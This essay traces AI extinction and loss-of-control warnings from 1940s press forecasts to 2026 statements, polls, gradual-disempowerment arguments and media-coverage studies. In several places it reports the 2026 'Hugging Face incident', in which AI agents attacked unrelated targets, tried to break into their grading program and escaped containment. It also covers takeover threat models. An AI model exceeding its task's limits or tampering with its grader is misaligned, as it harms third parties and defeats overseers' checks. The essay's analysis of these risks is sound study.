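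The word "extinction" does not appear in the joint text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought the omission was deliberate and sensible, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and that people had to coordinate "to survive".

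### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the decade was out. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

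The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combined two different claims into one, that "researchers" estimated a chance of more than 10 per cent "this decade". Coxon had described what other people believed could happen by about 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger had given his own estimate for a period ending in about 2036. The article itself quoted both men correctly.

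Other outlets also made people's claims sound stronger than they were. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the well-known safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People might survive a permanent loss of control, but the headline mentioned only extinction. According to the description of a broadcaster's report, Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), people in the industry said AI could "exterminate" humanity within the decade.

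Hinton, by then a Nobel laureate, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within ten years did not seem "an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific", and Hinton had more or less conceded the point. There are no past cases from which to calculate the number, so it reflects how worried an informed person is.

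Within days, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

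He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk, who now had his own AI company, wrote "Dario is right".

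Amodei had signed the extinction statement of 2023, but he wrote that the pause others proposed that year "made little sense". He argued that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two would let researchers learn from models that actually misbehaved. This is a reasonable defence of his change of mind, but it also means that the best time to slow down comes only after the systems have become dangerous.

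On 16 September Hinton spoke to members of Congress at the Capitol. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened the meeting as a private briefing, and that the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, were also due to speak. Because the briefing was private, the public knows Hinton's case mainly from his remarks to reporters. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he said lawmakers had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl", and said that AI was "going to get out of control unless we do something". The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council a week later.

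At the end of the month, Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" returned to the news when Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper warning that automating AI research could set one off. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported the paper as an appeal to governments.

### October and November 2026

A narrower appeal followed on 13 October, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking. They wanted developers to keep new models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, and they wanted a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, says they considered voluntary commitments insufficient.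 Six companies had signed such commitments at the White House in September, with no formal means of enforcement.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believed that people could build it safely. He rejected the idea that developing AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that careful companies and governments could make the risks very small.

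Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that careless developers could make matters worse. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complained that Amodei had asserted rather than argued that good engineering and moderate caution would be enough, and called even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". They disagree about whether known methods could keep a much more intelligent system under control, which is the most important step in any estimate of the danger. The summer's incidents and the companies' promises do not settle that question.

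Between 2023 and 2026, the laboratories' joint statements became less dramatic, while statements by individuals became more dramatic. In 2023 company leaders signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that contained no specific request. In 2026 their employees wrote about control and asked for particular tools, and mostly individuals speaking for themselves told the public that everyone might die.

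### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Besides the complaint that people have heard such warnings before, the best-known objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms.

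*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as encouraging hype and investment and giving technology executives a leading part in the debate. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Both premises are open to challenge. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about existential risk. More investment also does not necessarily distract anybody from present harms. But the paper grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well draw attention away from those harms.

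Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether news about AI's existential risks distracts readers from its immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

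The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, while concern about immediate harms stayed high. If concern were a fixed quantity, worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Across the experiments, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. The researchers do not seem to have wanted to defend the doomsayers, since Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) objects to that phrase but points out that any bias on her part would have run against the finding.

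The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, and it is unusually relevant to the press because the researchers tested headlines. But reading a few headlines in a survey is not like reading them every day for years. Survey respondents can also call every danger serious, whereas parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A critic can therefore accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found and still argue that extinction has taken over the agenda of governments.

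Some evidence also suggests that talk of extinction is not very effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy organisations, argue that it has not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. They report that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction might do better to talk about those subjects instead. However, the paper dates from November 2025, before campaigners could cite the Hugging Face incident.

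### Is it advertising?

Some sceptics took the AI companies' warnings as sales talk, because saying that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration to US regulators, the first formal step. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, suggested another motive. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he called the scenarios "sci-fi" and said they helped the laboratories to "recruit certain types of folks".

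He may well be right about recruitment, since Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsibility. But there are reasons to doubt that companies always act on warnings. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months after the March 2023 open letter, which he had signed. AFP reported that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to stop developing models if it could not control their risks, on the grounds that less cautious rivals would go ahead anyway.

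The objection is much weaker against people with nothing to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. Coxon also gave up his job, and he denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt". He said that executives played it down, choosing words that would "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. Outsiders can check actions that cost money more easily than private remarks. In August OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity.

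A warning could still be true if a commercial motive for it were proven, but the motive would be a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't come from the companies. Embedded evaluators could eventually supply such evidence.

### "Engineering failures"

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long denied that existing AI is on the way to becoming an existential threat. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of such a threat was "complete B.S.", because the models of the time were less intelligent than a house cat. He said they had no lasting memory, could not really reason or plan, and did not understand the physical world. In 2026 he did not sign the October letter, and he argued that the security incidents mainly reflected engineering failures.

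Some research supports him about the present. According to CityNews, researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They thought this could change if AI became part of launch decisions. RAND's scenario for an engineered disease also had people planning and carrying out the attack, which would make it a misuse of AI rather than a machine takeover.

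Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the extinction risk seriously, also told AFP that it does not concern current systems. He considered human misuse the greater danger for the next year or two. He and LeCun therefore agree about today's machines but disagree about what will follow and how soon. Asked how a superintelligent machine might kill everyone, Russell suggests engineered diseases, a provoked nuclear war or the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere. He adds that people are no better placed to answer than chimpanzees would be to say how humans could wipe them out. The comparison explains why a list of scenarios may be incomplete, but it does not show that any scenario would succeed. Coxon has admitted that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

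LeCun's description of the incidents is also less reassuring than it sounds, because when an AI system escapes the container engineers built for it, that is both an engineering failure and a loss of control. The question is whether better engineering can fix the fault. The scientists who signed the letter evidently hoped it could, since they asked for better containers. The argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous has dated more quickly. Models that LeCun might still have considered less intelligent than a cat found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

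### The cost of slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and calling the warnings a "hoax", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). He argues that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not, and that the harm to its wealth and military power is more certain than any danger from the machines. Slowing down would also delay the benefits. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, takes this concern seriously, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

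The employees who signed the July letter agreed that slowing down alone would be a disadvantage, and gave this as their reason for wanting an agreement that bound everybody. Amodei added that the United States need not lose its lead if it kept advanced chips away from China and stopped the theft of American models. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he insisted China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown.

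That answer may satisfy Washington, but it makes agreement with China harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A government is unlikely to help slow a race if the terms keep it in second place. A simpler reply to Trump is that winning is worthless if the winner cannot control the machine, but this persuades only people who already think loss of control is likely, which Trump does not.

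### What the polls asked

American pollsters asked about extinction repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 and got very different answers. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which a small majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a much larger majority were concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) summarises a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which only a third saw a high risk.

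| Poll | What respondents had to judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | How great the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

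The polls asked different questions and differed in who conducted them and how, so their figures don't show fear rising by 20 points and then collapsing within weeks. A person can be concerned about something unlikely, and can think a disaster "somewhat" likely without calling the risk high. Headlines hid these distinctions. In September The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) used wording that was close to a poll question. Two days later Landymore (2026) reported a Politico poll on the same subject under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a risk without being terrified. Terrified people would probably behave differently from the chatbot users in the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of whom found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

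The ABC poll is the most informative because its questions covered several dangers in the same terms. Extinction ranked last of the five reported. Hacking of secure computer systems ranked first, with 73 per cent rating it a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs at 65 per cent and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI at 62 per cent. This third danger is servitude through dependence on machines, much as Harold Nicolson feared in 1949. Nearly twice as many Americans rated it a high risk as did so for extinction. The parties also differed less over dependence, which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans rated a high risk, than over extinction, which 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans rated a high risk.

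Quinnipiac University found a similar order of worries. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

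## Early and later forecasts compared point by point

Newspapers in both 1950 and 2026 carried warnings from eminent scientists that people might lose control of their machines. The table compares press forecasts from 1946 to 1970 with public statements from 2014 to 2026. It gives the usual case in each row and some exceptions.

| | Press forecasts, 1946–1970 | Public statements, 2014–2026 |
|---|---|---|
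| Who speaks | A scientist, usually in a reporter's words, or the reporter | Researchers and company heads, often in texts they have signed |
| Mechanism | Machines take over tasks and then decisions; occasionally they rebel or design better machines | Machines much cleverer than people pursue the wrong goals and resist correction |
| End state | Mostly servitude or dependence, sometimes replacement, rarely extinction | Extinction or permanent loss of control; some statements add lost jobs and lost freedom |
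| Date given | None for machine rule; 1960 to 1970 for automatic factories (Wiener); three to eight years for human-level machines (Minsky, 1970) | None in the 2023 extinction statement; individuals often say within ten years |
| Evidence offered | The speed of calculators, their likeness to brains, a checkers program, old stories | Theoretical arguments; from 2026 also break-ins by AI agents |
| Remedy proposed | Usually none; sometimes wiser use, or solving the problem of control first | A pause, a ban, outside evaluators, international standards |
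| Audience asked to act | Usually nobody in particular; sometimes scientists | AI companies, the US government, governments jointly |

The left column contains mostly reporters' versions of what scientists said, while the right contains mostly people's own words. Some of the differences between the columns may come from that alone, so it also helps to look at what modern newspapers print.

### What stayed the same

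People have compared computers with nuclear weapons throughout, but for different purposes. British reporters who compared the ACE with the atom bomb were only expressing a feeling, and Elon Musk did much the same when he called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", a remark that Oxford University Press quotes. The people who signed the 2023 statement wanted governments to take AI as seriously as nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are a poor model of how AI would cause harm. Someone has to launch a warhead, so it resembles misuse of AI more than loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton's "little Chernobyl" is a better comparison, because the operators at Chernobyl lost control of a machine they were running.

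Early and later forecasts match most closely on the machine that follows its instructions too literally, from Wiener's bottle factory to Bostrom's paper clip maker. But the match is mainly between researchers. Early newspaper readers rarely met the idea, because *The New York Times* never ran Wiener's article and headline writers turned his 1959 lecture into a dispute about evil machines. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was something like a real case of this literalness, since most people given the same test would have understood that breaking in was not allowed.

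Writers in both periods also discussed lost jobs and machine takeover together, but most early writers did not explain how one would lead to the other. Modern statements distinguish the two more carefully, though the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence still listed economic obsolescence alongside extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects them directly, arguing that people could lose control of society because it no longer needed their work.

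Experts warned against their own field in both periods, but many more did so in the later one. Wiener and Minsky did so in the early period, while Howard Aiken, Douglas Hartree and Arthur Samuel, who worked directly with the machines, took the other side. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed one letter. A warning is harder to dismiss as ignorance when it comes from the people building the machine. But reporters have always looked for insiders with something alarming to say, so the number of such quotations in newspapers is a poor measure of how common the opinion is.

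### What changed

The change from servitude to extinction is clearest in headlines and official speeches. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The *San Antonio Light* had printed an extinction forecast in 1937, but such forecasts were marginal then and are central now. The older fear has persisted alongside them. In the October 2026 poll, more Americans rated dependence on AI a high risk than rated extinction one.

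The change from journalists' speculation to signed statements is better supported. In 1950 *Time* attributed one of its two forecasts of machine rule to unnamed worriers and the other to nobody. People who sign a text are answerable for its exact words, and reporters can ask them what they meant. But signed statements tend to be vague, as the 2023 statement was, because the signatories have to agree on the wording. The *Time* writer needed nobody's agreement and could describe a whole sequence of events.

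Wiener and Minsky both gave dates for what machines would be able to do, while Stephen Hawking in 2014 and the signatories of 2023 gave none. Forecasts that give a date and a probability for the deaths themselves are new. Evan Hubinger's estimate is one example, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch made another in 2024, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Critch thought there was a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that people would gradually cede control of the earth to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that probability on 2030 to 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. Such figures are more useful than "some day" because people will be able to check them.

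Early and later forecasts both drew on analogy and on working systems. Wiener relied on a working checkers program in 1959, long before the thought experiments about superintelligence. The break-ins of 2026 brought working systems back into the argument, but only on loss of control.

### Gradual disempowerment

The servitude forecast survives in research as "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought, so each has to keep people alive, trained and fairly cooperative. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If machines come to do the work better and more cheaply, the protection disappears, and votes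 and strikes lose much of their force as well.

In the economy, people influence what companies make by spending their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product, and about 60 per cent goes to paying for labour. Companies grow coffee for people because people have money to buy it, and most have money because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, most people lose their income and, with it, that influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same sequence, from widespread use of AI to job losses to people being unable to afford to survive.

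The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things with one another could remove that limit by keeping an idea going without human believers.

Finally, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to shoot. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have much less to worry about. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

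Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income would shift the burden from one of these systems to another, because citizens would then depend completely on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because AI businesses can outbid them, and this could end in extinction. Neither outcome requires a machine that seeks power. Each AI system could follow its instructions perfectly while society drifted away from what people want, rather like Wiener's bottle factory on the scale of a civilisation.

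The argument closely follows the closing passage of Time's 1950 cover story, whose writer called the process "mental collectivization", a phrase that strongly evokes the Cold War.

1. **Machines take over more and more of the thinking.** The writer at *Time* gave no reason why people would allow this, except that it lifted a burden. Kulveit and colleagues add competition. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries.
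2. **People come to specialise in serving the machines.** Here the two accounts part. The servants in *Time* still do something that the machines need, and by Samuel Butler's reasoning that need gives them some protection. In the 2025 version the machines can manage without servants.
3. **Human brains grow smaller.** Kulveit and colleagues need no biology for this step. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, and they may stop before the machines can actually do the work.
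4. **The machines rule without seeming to.** This step is almost unchanged. Elections continue and politicians still pass laws, but AI systems draft the laws and advise on how to vote. *Time* compared people to ants in a colony. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "cattle in an industrial farm".

The later forecast is therefore better argued and considerably darker. It does not seem to derive from the earlier one, since the oldest work Kulveit and colleagues discuss in their survey of related ideas is a 2002 article by Bostrom.

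The argument depends mostly on its second step. They themselves say that labour's share of the American economy has stayed close to 60 per cent for more than a century, through every automation scare since the 1920s. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complicated ones, whereas AI could take over the complicated ones too. The mechanism weakens if there is always some valuable work that people do better or that customers want a person to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies a related assumption they share, that AI will keep improving without interruption.

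The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal, which is a reason for some hope and for strengthening them early.

A third objection is that people would still own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the English landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is fair evidence for relative disempowerment, in which owners lose influence, but it offers little support for absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats did not starve.

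The proposed remedies, which are modest compared with the danger, include measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues progressively, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building faster democratic procedures. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden use is, the more companies and countries will try to get round the limits. They also write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

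### Counting the coverage

The longest count of AI coverage is by Fast and Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it.

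Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Coverage fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s, but the fear was still rare, with 231 mentions in the whole collection. Some of those may be mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if only one of the three workers reported it.

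They also looked at summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986, but found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. "Robot" mostly referred to guided missiles in the 1950s and to spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The first worry about AI taking jobs appeared in the early 1980s. That late date is almost certainly an effect of the search terms, which did not include "electronic brain" or "automation". Without those terms, the count cannot show how common the early forecasts were.

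Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the most direct measure of extinction stories for the years after ChatGPT, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported some harm from AI. Existential risk appeared in 7.24 per cent of those, and societal risks such as job losses and election fakery appeared in 50.6 per cent. Existential risk appeared in less than 3 per cent of all the articles collected. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did not always agree with human coders about an article's category, and many articles behind paywalls were missing.

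*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same three researchers, gives a seemingly larger figure. It placed 20 per cent of the American articles about harm in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category is too broad for the 20 per cent to measure doomsday coverage. It includes left-leaning outlets' stories about chatbots with flimsy safeguards as well as articles about extinction and loss of control, which were more common in right-leaning outlets.

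These numbers do not support the complaint from technologists, reported in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) does not support it either. That study examined 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year before generative AI took off, and found a cautious tone and more interest in current uses than in speculative futures. But a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20, and a few prominent extinction stories could influence readers more than hundreds of articles about office software.

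Americans get more warnings about AI than people elsewhere. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles ran from January 2022 to September 2024. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk or regulation. The gap shrank to 5 points once they adjusted for the generally gloomier tone of North American news.

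Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 per cent of articles on other subjects. They chose the second group from articles that had turned up in a search for AI but were mainly about something else, so it was not quite a sample of ordinary news.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) counts the most recent coverage of any study, using 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published from 2016 to 2025. The share containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis" rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. The two terms could refer to different things, however, and Shen found four recurring topics in which few or none of the leading articles concerned any danger from AI.

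Shen then compared the other fourteen topics with a standard list of AI risks. They matched privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and economic and environmental harm, but none matched the safety of AI systems, the category that would include loss of control. The method works on whole topics, so it can miss individual stories, such as the *Journal*'s "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The study also stops in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

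Some old arguments continue in new terms. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found that one of the main disputes was whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a mind. *Time* had raised a similar question in the heading "Ruler or Tool?" above its passage about the ants.

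## Whether the failed early forecasts count against the later ones

People who doubt the present warnings about AI often argue that experts and newspapers also warned of a machine takeover in the 1940s and 1950s, and that because it did not happen, similar warnings deserve little weight today. Several of the modern writers who collect the old newspaper stories make this argument.

The January 2018 blog post from Oxford University Press introduced the stories about monsters and serfs with "Déjà vu". Its author concluded that the time to plan for a machine dystopia or utopia was "far off, if it ever comes at all". Turing had expected in 1952 that no computer would pass his test for at least 100 years, and the author saw nothing in the progress since then to cast doubt on this. ChatGPT came out less than five years after the post. The author also compared AI with space travel, saying that nobody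 regards space travel as a catastrophic risk just because future astronauts might bring back incurable diseases. But NASA quarantined the first men to walk on the moon for about three weeks in case they had brought back germs.

Pessimists Archive wrote that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true", and neither did Butler's. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies treated fear of AI as one more panic in a long line, and wrote that every earlier one had turned out to be mistaken. For example, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the earth could not support 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years.

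The last example is a strange choice, because the pundit was right that a deadly pandemic was a real danger, and estimates that include unreported deaths are at least twice as high as Lewis's figure. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts as a threat to human existence. So some warnings of this kind are justified, and a list of panics doesn't help anyone tell which.

A more formal version of the argument uses base rates, or how often something has happened before. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. But every species has a base rate of zero until it dies out, and most species that have ever lived have died out. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post by a writer on the other side of the debate, calls the argument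 a naive extrapolation from the past, technically valid but weak.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done great harm. He argues that anyone drawing a lesson from past panics would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. He applies the same test to his own side. Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander once liked this story, but admits that it, like a single false alarm, proves little about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

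In *The doomers were right*, the pseudonymous blogger algon33 argues that people who feared earlier technologies were often right about the changes that followed. For example, machines did put textile workers out of work. But a change is not necessarily a catastrophe, and a few correct predictions are easy to find among thousands of gloomy ones.

### Which forecasts actually failed

A reader's comment under the Pessimists Archive article offers another reply, that Wiener and his contemporaries underestimated how hard it would be to build a machine with general intelligence, and that nobody had come close to building one until now. If so, they were wrong about the difficulty, but their warnings about the danger remain untested. This can be checked against what they predicted and when they expected it, since some of them gave dates.

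| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1946: people will put a question to a machine as easily as to a person | About 1976 | Chatbots made this true for millions of people in about 2022 |
| Wiener, 1950: automatic factories, if misused, will cause a depression far worse than the 1930s | 1960 to 1970 | No such depression |
| Wiener, 1950: engineers will build "humanoid slaves" | About 1975 | Missed |
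| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | It took until 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962: machines will design better machines, causing an explosive development in science | 1978 | Missed |

Nearly all of these forecasts are about what machines would be able to do, and none is that machines would rule or kill people by a certain date. The reader's reply works well for the forecasts about ability, because a machine that was never built gives no evidence of whether it would have been dangerous. The reply works less well for Wiener's forecast of a depression. Factories did automate a great deal, though less completely than he expected, and the economy produced other jobs, so he seems to have misjudged the danger of automation as well as its difficulty.

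In 1959 Good's central guess for a really useful artificial brain was about 1979. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser (2016), he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years his date moved 15 years later, so the expected wait grew from about 20 years to about 24.

Luke Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risk, and he thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme the forecasts were. Simon's 1960 forecast is one of his examples, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This softens Simon's forecast about employment but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do, since a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine can also do.

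Muehlhauser's case against the 1970 *Life* article is stronger, so the table omits the article's forecast of three to eight years. He cites two histories of AI that describe Minsky's written denial of the quotations, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the three-to-eight-year quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. If Raphael was right, Darrach did not see the robot push the block off the platform, although he wrote as if he had. But in 1967 Minsky himself wrote a forecast of artificial intelligence "within a generation", and that was wrong too.

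Most of the early forecasts of machine rule had no date, including Butler's, the Brooklyn headline about McCulloch, the closing passage of *Time*'s 1950 cover story and Wiener's 1959 lecture. Turing allowed a thousand years, of which more than nine hundred remain. These forecasts can't have failed yet, so Pessimists Archive is too quick to say that the prophecies of machine dominance did not come true. But that doesn't count in their favor either, since a forecast without a date can't fail.

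Other forecasts came partly true. In a magazine column in 1988, the roboticist Rodney Brooks mocked Edmund Berkeley for expecting in 1949 that machines would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. When he republished the column in 2025 as *AI: great expectations*, he conceded that machines could now do the first two jobs. He called Berkeley "directionally right", but pointed out that Berkeley had extrapolated from how fast computers could multiply. By Brooks's figures, the machines that now translate are about 100 billion times faster than those of 1949. Berkeley had no way of knowing whether or when anybody would build them, so his forecast was little more than a guess, even though part of it came true.

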